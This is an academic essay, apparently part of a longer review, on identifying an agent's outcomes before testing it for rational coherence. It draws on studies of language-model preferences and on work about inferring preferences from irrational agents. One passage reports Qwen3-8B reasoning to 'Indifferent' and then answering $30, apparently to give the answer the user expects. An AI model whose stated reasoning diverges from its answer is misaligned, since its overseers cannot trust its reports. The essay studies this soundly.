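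Models complied with the axioms more often when they generated reasoning before answering. Tak and colleagues conclude that models that don't reason first often fail basic requirements of rationality, and that researchers shouldn't use them in economic or game-theoretic settings. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar pattern in earlier work, where models chose almost completely rationally when they reasoned step by step, but were noisy and sometimes ignored probabilities when they didn't.

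The prompts for continuity and independence instruct the model to maximise its monetary gain. This fixes both the outcomes and their ranking, so the tests measure how well the model pursues a goal the experimenters gave it. A model could pass by following the instruction even if its choices would be inconsistent without it, and it might fail only because it is bad at arithmetic.

The continuity test can also pass an agent that violates continuity. Suppose an agent refuses any chance of ending up with $10, however small. It will take the $20 until the chance of $30 reaches 100%, then switch once and pass, although no gamble between $30 and $10 is exactly as good to it as $20. A model that switches back and forth will fail, but its choices conflict with independence. For example, a gamble with a 50% chance of $30 is an equal mixture of gambles with 40% and 60% chances, so a model that prefers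 $20 to both of those should also prefer $20 to the mixture.

The transitivity test leaves more room for doubt about what the outcomes are. Staying silent while someone dies seems worse if a lie would have saved him than if the only alternative was a truth that would also have led to his death. A model that distinguished these cases could make cyclic choices for the same sort of reason as Maurice, and the test would count them as a violation.

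A model may not treat sums of money as outcomes. Tak and colleagues print the reasoning that Qwen3-8B generated when they asked whether it preferred $20 or $30. The text alternates between whether an AI can receive money and what answer the user expects. It concludes with "Indifferent", but the model then answers $30. If this text reflects what produced the answer, the relevant outcomes may have been closer to "gives the expected answer" and "gives the wrong answer" than to $30 and $20.

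### Sentences as outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used a much wider range of outcomes. They wrote 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models which of two implied states of the world they would prefer. They asked about each pair several times in both orders, then fitted a model in which each description has an average utility plus random variation.

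As the language models got larger, their choices looked more like those of an expected-utility maximiser. In the largest, which date from 2024, the chance of a cycle among three randomly drawn outcomes was below 1%, compared with 25% if the models had answered by tossing a coin. The utility of a lottery also moved closer to the expected utility of its prizes, even when the prompt didn't give the probabilities. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average for the individual candidates, weighted by their chances of winning, as Jeffrey's formula requires. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

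Their analysis assumes that a description stands for the same outcome in every comparison. But the prompt is about the state of the world that each description implies, and that state might change with the alternative. For example, getting a parrot could imply one state of the world when the alternative is a sum of money and another when it is a new legal right for AI systems.

The low rate of cycles is also weaker evidence of coherent preferences than it seems. Three outcomes drawn at random from 500 will usually be far apart in value, so a model with only a rough ranking would seldom produce a cycle. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used outcomes closer together. They turned 100 of the descriptions into "ladders" of seven versions, each with more of some desirable feature than the one before, and compared every version with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each.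 A model with coherent preferences should choose a better version over a given statement at least as often as it chooses a worse version over that statement.

On average, only 59.5% of these seven-step sequences never decreased. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 did best, with 80.1% when it reasoned before answering. Larger models weren't reliably more consistent. Without reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 41.3%, and its smaller Mini version scored 54.1%. Reasoning raised these scores to 58.6% and 74.3%, but lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5% to 70.7%.

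The test depends on the ladders being in the right order. Opus 4.6 wrote them, which may have helped its own score, and human reviewers marked 35 for revision. Ajayi and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 judge the order and discarded the ladders on which it disagreed too much. This resembles Broome's rule, with a language model supplying the theory of good reasons. But they also had the tested models compare the versions on each ladder directly, and the models chose the better version 97.3% of the time. So the contradictions are mostly among a model's own choices. For example, a model may choose the better version over the worse one and the worse one over some other statement, yet choose that statement over the better version.

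A sequence fails if it dips at any of its six steps, even by one answer in 20, so the 59.5% pass rate doesn't mean that 40% of the models' preferences are inconsistent. If dips occurred independently, that pass rate would mean that about one step in twelve dipped. An agent with a fixed utility function would also produce some dips if it made random errors. Ajayi and colleagues reply that the models usually chose the same option in nearly all 20 trials, so random errors probably don't explain most of the failures.

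The two studies are compatible, since a model could rank very different outcomes reliably and similar ones badly. Andrews regards the finding that coherence emerges with scale as contested.

### When the options change places

Language models sometimes answer "A" regardless of which option is listed first. Tak and colleagues count this as a violation of completeness, while Mazeika and colleagues count it as indifference because each option gets half the choices when the two orders are averaged.

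They have some evidence for their reading. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when the options were $3,000 and a car. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car. Averaging over both orders also made their fitted utilities much better at predicting held-out choices.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models had to choose between identical investment portfolios. On a measure of how evenly a model treats the two, one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 0.836 and Google's Gemma 4 scored 0.000. Gemma's answers look irrational if they show strict preferences, because no utility function can rank a portfolio above itself. But a model that is indifferent still has to choose, and always choosing the same letter is no less rational than tossing a coin.

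These three studies also measure completeness differently. Suppose a model answers "A" to every question:

| What the test counts as completeness | The model's score |
|---|---|
| Choosing the same option in both orders | 0% |
| Strongly favouring one option, after averaging both orders | The lowest possible |
| Answering with one of the permitted labels | 100% |

By the last measure, which is the one in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Gemma 4 scored above 0.999.

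Averaging can make a model look indifferent when it isn't responding to the options. Tak and colleagues offered models a bet on an urn with a known mix of balls or one with an unknown mix. A version of the model Olmo3-7B seemed indifferent between them, but its choices mostly followed the order of the options. Improving one option, as with GPT-4o and the car, helps distinguish indifference from ignoring the options. An indifferent agent will switch to the improved option, while a model that ignores the options will keep giving the same letter.

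Smaller increases in the cash amount would distinguish indifference from a preferential gap. If GPT-4o also answered "A" in both orders for the car and $3,100, it couldn't be indifferent in both cases while preferring $3,100 to $3,000. The published example jumps from $3,000 to $10,000, so it can't distinguish the two.

### Different words and different roles

Mazeika and colleagues also translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the request, relabelled the options and put the questions after long passages of code. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities from the different versions were highly correlated.

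Even if the utilities from two wordings have a correlation as high as 0.95, the model will rank about one pair in ten in opposite ways, assuming the utilities are normally distributed. These reversals are all violations if the wording makes no difference to the outcome, but if every wording has its own outcomes, none of them are. It's hard to see how a typing error could change the outcomes, but a translation might, if a word has slightly different implications in the other language.

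Andrews wants reversals of this kind to count as violations. He suggests writing the formal choice problem first, then describing it in several ways and treating the answers as choices about the same problem. The formal problem then determines the outcomes, and the analyst must ensure that the descriptions are equivalent.

Andrews treats roles differently. If a prompt tells the model that it is, say, a weather forecaster or a shopper, he would keep that role fixed within each batch of questions, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 answer as various American politicians and compared the resulting utilities. The correlation was 0.98 between Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 between Sanders and Donald Trump. By the same calculation as before, the model would reverse its ranking of about 6% of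 pairs when switched from Sanders to Ocasio-Cortez, and about 46% when switched from Sanders to Trump.

If the role is not part of the outcome, Llama's choices as Sanders and as Trump contradict each other on nearly half of all pairs. If every outcome includes the role, the whole record passes the test exactly when the choices in each role pass on their own, as with outcomes tagged by day. Treating each role as a separate agent gives the same result.

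Holding the role fixed doesn't guarantee consistency. Andrews cites a 2025 paper in which Wen found that giving a model a specialised persona, such as an economist or a biotechnology expert, made its budget choices substantially less consistent.

It can be unclear whether a prompt changes the wording of a question or the role the model plays. Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to pretend to be afraid, and it almost stopped gambling. If an analyst treats this instruction as a change of wording, they will find a contradiction wherever the model accepted a gamble before the instruction and refused the same one after it. An analyst who treats it as a new role will test the frightened answers separately, as Tak and colleagues did for several emotions. They found that compliance with the axioms fell only modestly.

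### Can a model that passes still fail?

Andrews proposes using tests like these to train models as well as to evaluate them. He describes three penalties, each based on a theorem that gives the conditions under which some consistent set of beliefs or preferences could explain a model's answers. The first penalty applies to probabilities. Suppose a model assigns a 60% chance to rain in Boston tomorrow and a 60% chance to dry weather. Someone could sell it a bet on each outcome for 60 cents, with each winning bet paying $1. The seller would collect $1.20 and pay out $1 whatever the weather. The penalty is the largest profit that someone betting against the model can guarantee per dollar staked, which is ten cents here.

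The second penalty, for budget choices, is one minus Afriat's index. The third applies when a model divides a budget among securities that pay in different states. It tests whether one set of probabilities and one utility function for money could explain all the choices. Andrews says nobody seems to have run a test of this third kind on language models.

Andrews claims that once a model has passed, no other test of the same answers can show that it is irrational. This is true if the outcomes stay fixed. For example, if a choice record satisfies Fishburn's condition, any further test that rejected it would also reject an expected-utility maximiser who had made the same choices.

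But the claim fails if a later analyst may merge outcomes. Suppose a model chooses 100 for certain over an even chance of 250 when asked in English, but chooses the gamble when asked in French. The model passes if the first analyst treats prizes in the two languages as different outcomes. If a second analyst treats them as the same, the two choices have opposite vectors and the model fails on the same data.

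Andrews's rule for paraphrases would rule out the first analyst's description. His rule for roles allows a similar description, because a model could pass in every role but fail when someone combines the batches. Andrews also mentions a version of the third test in which money may be worth more in some states than in others, perhaps because the agent expects to need it more. The same sum is then a different outcome in each state, so some models that fail the original test could pass this one.

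The penalty for probabilities has the same weakness, even though it involves no preferences. It assumes that "rain" and "stays dry" can't both be true. If the model classifies a day with a few drops as both rainy and dry, and gives such a day at least a 20% chance, its two answers are consistent. The bettor could also lose money, because both bets would pay out on such a day.

If training penalises a model for giving different answers to two descriptions of the same formal problem, the model should learn to ignore the differences between the descriptions. The analyst's list of outcomes could then fit the model's choices more accurately, but partly because training had removed distinctions the model used to make.

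## Learning the agent's outcomes from its choices and from other evidence

An analyst can treat a list of the agent's outcomes as a hypothesis and offer the agent trades that might refute it. Alphonso could start with Beatriz's own explanation, that she wants fruit that will keep.

### Changing one thing at a time

Alphonso first offers Beatriz a fresh orange for an overripe one and a penny, so that the oranges differ only in freshness. He then finds equally fresh fruit and asks Callisto and Deion to repeat their original trades, for a penny each.

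| Does she pay for a fresher orange? | Does she make both trades when all the fruit is equally fresh? | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Freshness explains the original reversal |
| Yes | Yes | Freshness matters to her, but it doesn't explain the reversal |
| No | No | Something other than freshness explained the reversal, and it has changed |
| No | Yes | Freshness doesn't matter to her, and the reversal remains |

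If she makes both trades with equally fresh fruit, she may be inconsistent, or she may care about something else Alphonso hasn't noticed, such as the pleasure of saying yes to her friends.

Alphonso can control for some features he hasn't thought of by tossing a coin to decide which friend brings the fresher fruit. If Beatriz is fond of Callisto, that will then affect her choices of fresh and overripe fruit about equally. But the coin toss can't separate freshness from things that always come with it, such as firmness, which require a more specific test. Beatriz said she wanted fruit that would last more than seven days, so she should pay to exchange fruit that will last five days for fruit that will last nine, but not to exchange nine days for thirteen. Someone who just likes firm fruit would probably pay both times.

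He can't test every pair this way, because ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 possible kinds of fruit and 523,776 pairs to compare. If each feature always adds or subtracts the same amount of utility, ten trades are enough to find out which features matter. But that shortcut fails for someone who wants fresh grapes for eating and overripe oranges for marmalade.

The observer also can't hold the time of the trades fixed, because the second trade always comes after the first. He has to assume that timing affects Beatriz's choices only through things he can vary or measure, such as how hungry she is. The offers may also change what she believes. If a man at the market keeps offering her better fruit for a penny, she may start to suspect that something is wrong with it.

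### Predicting choices that played no part in the description

A more general check is to use some of the choices to work out a description of the outcomes, and then use that description to predict the rest. Suppose Alphonso records 20 trades and uses ten of them to arrive at the description by freshness, with a utility of 1 for fruit that will keep and 0 for fruit that won't. If he then predicts the other ten correctly, the chance of doing as well by tossing a coin is 1 in 1,024.

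Tagged outcomes can't pass this check, because every new trade has new tags. If Alphonso makes a prediction by reusing an earlier orange's utility for a new orange, he is treating the two as the same outcome and no longer using the tags.

The tagged utility function is the list of choices in another form. Alphonso learned only which of two lotteries the agent took in each choice, and the opposite choice would only have reversed the signs of the utilities with that choice's tag. Anyone who knows the lotteries can therefore work out the function from the list of choices, or the list from the function. Either way, recording n choices takes n bits.

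If Beatriz's choices follow a real regularity, Alphonso can record them in less space. Suppose he can write the freshness rule in 30 bits, and it correctly gives 97 of 100 trades. He needs another 7 bits to record the number of exceptions and 18 to record where they fall, which makes 55 bits instead of the 100 needed to list every trade. If Beatriz had chosen by tossing coins, the chance that any 30-bit rule would fit all 100 trades would have been less than one in a billion trillion, provided Alphonso fixed his way of writing rules in advance. With only ten trades, though, the list takes just 10 bits, which is shorter than the rule.

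The three exceptions might be slips, changes of mind, or signs of another feature. If they all involved melons, Alphonso can add a short clause about melons and test it on the next melon. If he finds no pattern, he can't tell which explanation is right.

Prediction has a more serious limit, because an agent can be inconsistent in a regular way. Herb might make the same circular choices between car makers' shares a hundred times in a row. A three-line rule would predict all of them, and so would a utility function of about the same length that treats Fiat as two outcomes. So an analyst can learn which features of a situation an agent responds to without learning whether those features belong in its outcomes.

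He also needs a reason to think that what he has learned will apply to new cases. Chambers and colleagues assume that the agent prefers more to less. They note that this assumption has no reasonable counterpart for places at different schools, because everyone would have to agree on which school was best. Alphonso has the same problem with oranges and grapes.

### Building outcomes from descriptions of options

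Some theorists have tried to derive outcomes from an agent's preferences instead of assuming the outcomes at the start. In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2009) start with short programs that describe what the agent can do. A program is either a basic choice, such as "take the oranges", or an instruction that depends on a test, such as "if it rains, take the oranges; otherwise take the grapes". They prove that if the agent's preferences between programs satisfy a condition called cancellation, there are states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities for which the agent always prefers the program with the higher expected utility.

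Roughly, cancellation says this. Take two lists of programs that contain the same basic choices the same number of times, however the tests turn out. The agent can't strictly prefer every program in the first list to the one beside it in the second. The idea is similar to Fishburn's condition for lotteries. These two choices violate cancellation:

| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | Oranges if it rains, otherwise apples | Grapes if it rains, otherwise apples |
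| Second choice | Grapes if it rains, otherwise pears | Oranges if it rains, otherwise pears |

If it rains, each column yields oranges and grapes. If it doesn't, each yields apples and pears.

Blume and colleagues conclude that an observer can in principle test for expected utility without knowing the agent's states or outcomes. They complain that ordinary experiments test simultaneously whether the subject is consistent and whether she understands the problem as the experimenter does. They say their own theory can be refuted directly by choices.

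But the theory still requires the observer to know when two options are the same. Beatriz's original trades contradict each other immediately if her basic choices are "take the oranges" and "take the grapes", but not if they are "accept Callisto's offer" and "accept Deion's offer", each with its own refusal. So Alphonso now has to work out which options Beatriz treats as the same, rather than which outcomes. Similarly, an agent who thought of the two offers of oranges in the table above as different options wouldn't violate anything.

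The outcomes that come out of the construction aren't unique. Suppose Beatriz values fruit differently in different weather, and v(s, x) is what fruit x in weather s contributes to her ranking of programs. We can make "fruit x in weather s" an outcome, choose any probability p(s) above zero for each kind of weather, and set

u(s, x) = v(s, x) / p(s).

A change in an outcome's probability can be offset by a change in its utility when we calculate expected utility. If oranges in the rain contribute 3 to expected utility, they could have a utility of 6 with a 50% chance of rain, or 4 with a 75% chance. Blume and colleagues accept that talk of beliefs and desires makes sense here only if the chosen outcomes have "some justification external to our theory".

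They also assume that the agent has a theory of the world, a set of tests that it takes to be true whatever happens. In a 1982 experiment by McNeil and colleagues, people chose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. Radiation was preferred by 18% of those who read how many of 100 patients would survive, and by 44% of those who read how many would die. If someone's theory includes the fact that 90 patients live exactly when ten die, cancellation requires her to make the same choice both times. If it doesn't, she can switch and still maximise expected utility. The observer therefore has to know which descriptions the agent regards as equivalent, which is close to knowing which outcomes it regards as the same.

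The observer also needs the right vocabulary. In another of their examples, one investor in Google looks at its price-to-earnings ratio, and another consults astrological tables. An analyst who never thought to check the position of the moon might find the second investor's trades senseless. *Language-based Decisions (2021)* develops the same approach with basic choices of the form "do φ", where φ is a sentence that the action makes true. Alphonso could describe a trade as "make it true that I have three oranges" or "make it true that I have three oranges that will keep", but he would have to know which sentence Beatriz has in mind.

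Choices between menus can also reveal an agent's possible future tastes, which the analyst doesn't see. David Kreps in 1979, and Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini in 2001, considered agents who choose a menu now and an item from it later. Suppose a diner would rather book a restaurant that serves fish and steak than one that serves only fish or only steak. If she knew which dish she would want, the longer menu would be no better for her than the short menu with that dish. But suppose she is equally likely to want either, and gets a utility of 1 from the dish she wants and 0 from the other. Each short menu is then worth 0.5 and the long one 1. The analyst can infer from her preference for the longer menu that she has two possible future tastes. He still has to assume that the fish is the same on both menus, because she may instead prefer the longer menu because she thinks restaurants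 with longer menus cook better fish.

Franz Dietrich and Christian List's theory of reason-based choice comes closest to what Alphonso needs. It explains an agent's choices by the properties that motivate the agent and how the agent ranks combinations of them. Alphonso could list the kind of fruit, its freshness and whether Beatriz already owned it, then look for the fewest properties that explain her trades. Freshness alone would explain them, but so would a preference for fruit she didn't already own, since both trades brought her some. The trades with equally fresh fruit would distinguish these explanations, because someone who wanted new fruit would still make both.

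| What the agent chooses between | What the analyst can derive | What he has to know already |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | Some set of states and outcomes that fits | Which options are the same, the tests, and which tests the agent regards as equivalent |
| Menus | Possible future tastes | Which items on different menus are the same |
| Options with listed properties | Which properties could motivate the agent | Which properties to consider |

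### Separating goals from mistakes

An agent may also be bad at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a computer program that watches a person and tries to work out the person's goals. A reward function R represents those goals by giving a number to every action in every situation. A planner p, which includes all the person's biases and mistakes, turns a reward function into a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann make the task easier by assuming that the program already knows the person's whole policy π. The program still has to find the planner and reward function for which p(R) = π.

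Without further assumptions, any reward function is possible. Whatever R is, some planner ignores it and produces π anyway.

The natural response is to look for the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. They find that these pairs are all close to the simplest possible:

| Planner | Reward function | What it would mean for Beatriz |
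|---|---|---|
| Ignores rewards and follows π | 0 for every action | She wants nothing, and just trades |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π requires, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π requires, 0 for anything else | She wants to avoid exactly what she does |

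Each of these pairs takes only a few more instructions to write down than the policy itself. No pair that fits the policy can be much simpler than the policy, because the pair can be used to generate it. The reward function in the middle row closely resembles the one Shah gave his twitching robot.

Simplicity also does little to distinguish a reasonable explanation from its opposite. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as if its sign were reversed. Then −p with the reward function −R produces the same policy as p with R. Beatriz might want fruit that will keep and be good at choosing it, or she might want fruit that will spoil and consistently choose the opposite of what she wants.

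Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the reasonable explanation is *more* complex than these strange ones, but their argument for this is weaker. They point out that human biases are intricate. In one experiment, people whose social security numbers ended in high digits offered more for goods after thinking about those digits, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. But any description of the policy has to include this behaviour too, and the shortest one might state what people want and how they go wrong. In that case the reasonable explanation would be among the simplest, though the strange ones would still be nearly as short.

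A small difference in length between two explanations might matter. If we halve an explanation's prior probability for every extra bit, a ten-bit difference favors the shorter one by about 1,000 to 1. But lengths depend on the programming language, and changing the language could easily reverse a difference of ten bits, so such a difference seems a poor basis for deciding whether Beatriz likes fresh fruit.

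More observation doesn't help if two explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later post by Armstrong, compares them to general relativity and a theory in which invisible angels push everything around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment changes the relative probability of the two. This hardly matters in physics, since we can use either theory to make predictions, but it matters a great deal if someone is going to act on the preferences. A commenter on the post suggests that a coffee drinker might not really want coffee but be unable to wake up without it, or might really want heroin and be making a mistake by not trying it.

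Armstrong and Mindermann contrast this with an ambiguity that more observation can resolve. If an agent is perfectly rational, an observer who sees it in a wide enough range of environments can work out its rewards, apart from the arbitrary zero and unit. Alphonso was doing this when he varied the fruit. If Beatriz may be irrational in some unknown way, he can still learn from his experiments what she will do, but not what she wants.

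Their program already has a way to tell situations apart, so unknown outcomes are an additional problem. The original fruit trades could come from someone who sorts fruit by freshness and chooses well, or from someone who sorts it by kind and chooses erratically. Alphonso can use Beatriz's trades as evidence about her outcomes if he assumes that she maximises expected utility, or as evidence about whether she does if he already knows her outcomes. If he starts out knowing neither, he can't learn both from the trades.

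The experiment with social security numbers has the same difficulty. To call the effect a bias, we have to assume that chocolate bought after thinking of a high number is the same outcome as chocolate bought after thinking of a low one. Almost everyone would agree, but this is a judgement about what is worth caring about, and we didn't get it by watching people buy chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann call such judgements normative assumptions. They think people must share many of them, because we often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. But when Slovic and Tversky asked people in 1974 what it was rational to choose in the Allais problems, people gave different answers, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

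Whether an observer who knows an agent's policy and planner can deduce its reward function depends on the planner, although *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities (2022)* supposes that anyone who knew both for a person could do so. *Human irrationality (2021)* constructs problems in which a rational agent would behave the same way whatever its rewards were, while the behaviour of a certain irrational agent would identify them exactly. Mistakes can be informative in ordinary cases too. A perfectly rational shopper always takes the better orange, so her choices don't show how strongly she prefers it. Under the logit model of errors, a shopper who takes it 73% of the time has a utility difference of 1 between the oranges, and one who takes it 95% of the time has a difference of about 3.

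This works only if the model of errors is right. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent (2026)* considers agents that are still learning how to get what they want. If an observer assumes only that the agent's average regret shrinks towards zero as it learns, he can't in general conclude anything about its preferences except which action it prefers in each situation. If he assumes the logit model, he can limit the error in his estimate of the rewards, and the limit depends on how often the agent visited each situation. But the paper notes that an agent would make mistakes in exactly this way only if it knew the values of its actions perfectly, and people don't.

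### Asking, and other evidence

Alphonso got the idea of freshness from Beatriz and might have taken a long time to think of it himself, so asking is a good way to find hypotheses. Asking before the trades is even better, because she can't then invent an explanation to fit them. If she says she wants fruit to last more than seven days, and then pays for fruit that lasts nine days instead of five but not for fruit that lasts thirteen instead of nine, it would be unreasonable to doubt her.

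However, her answers are only indirect evidence of her preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann mention evidence that people's assessments of their own values change with the order of the questions. Asking first may also change what she does later, since someone who has just stated a rule may try to follow it.

Understanding her answer may require some of the same assumptions as understanding her trades. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we can infer someone's beliefs and desires from her actions only if we assume she is somewhat rational. *Decision Theory*, by Johanna Thoma, explains that he later used expected utility theory to work out what a person's sentences mean as well. If he was right, Alphonso can't use Beatriz's words to show that she is rational without already assuming that she is to some extent. He can still assume that she is mostly sensible and look for particular failures,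 which is probably how most of us understand other people.

Alphonso can also watch what she tries to find out. If she turns over every orange to look for soft spots, or pays a penny to see when the grapes were picked, she probably expects what she learns to affect her choice. Someone who cared only about the kind of fruit would have no reason to check, except curiosity. He still can't tell whether she cares about the picking date itself or about something it indicates, such as taste.

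Even a scan of Beatriz's brain might not solve the problem. Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of a human brain would be enough, and guessed that it wouldn't unless we also had a way to infer the person's beliefs, preferences and biases from the model. If Alphonso found that one group of Beatriz's neurons responds to freshness, he would still have to decide whether it represented something she wanted or a bias in how she chose.

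### Whether there is anything more to find

This evidence may or may not bear on Beatriz's outcomes, depending on whether her preferences are judgements that explain her choices or just dispositions to choose. Philosophers disagree about which kind of preference decision theory should be about.

Daniel Hausman thinks preferences are mental states in which a person compares options in light of everything that matters to her. Dietrich and List also think preferences are mental states, and compare them to the unobservable things other sciences use to explain observations. On this view, there can be a fact about how Beatriz divides up fruit even if none of her choices would reveal it. What she says, what she notices and what happens in her brain are evidence about it.

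On the behavioural view, her preferences are just patterns in what she chooses or would choose. They go beyond Alphonso's records because they include what she would do if he offered her a melon. But if two descriptions agree about every choice she could face, no further fact makes one of them the correct one. Herb violates the vNM axioms under one description and satisfies them under a finer one. If both descriptions fit everything he would do, on this view it makes no sense to ask which outcomes are really his, and Alphonso hasn't missed anything.

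The behavioural view may not avoid mental states entirely. To describe the choice of the shopper who thought the banana was wax, we need to know what she thought was on offer. Thoma, who defended the behavioural view in 2021, accepts that its supporters need to refer to some mental states to describe an agent's options. But she thinks they can still treat preferences between those options as patterns of choice. Accepting a role for mental states is a large concession in Alphonso's case, because he was wrong about what Beatriz thought she was choosing between.

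If Maurice and the man who has never thought about cowardice would respond in the same way to every possible offer, they have the same preferences on the behavioural view. Their preferences may still differ on the mental view, since only Maurice distinguishes between two ways of staying at home. Alphonso might find this out by asking each of them why he went to the mountains.
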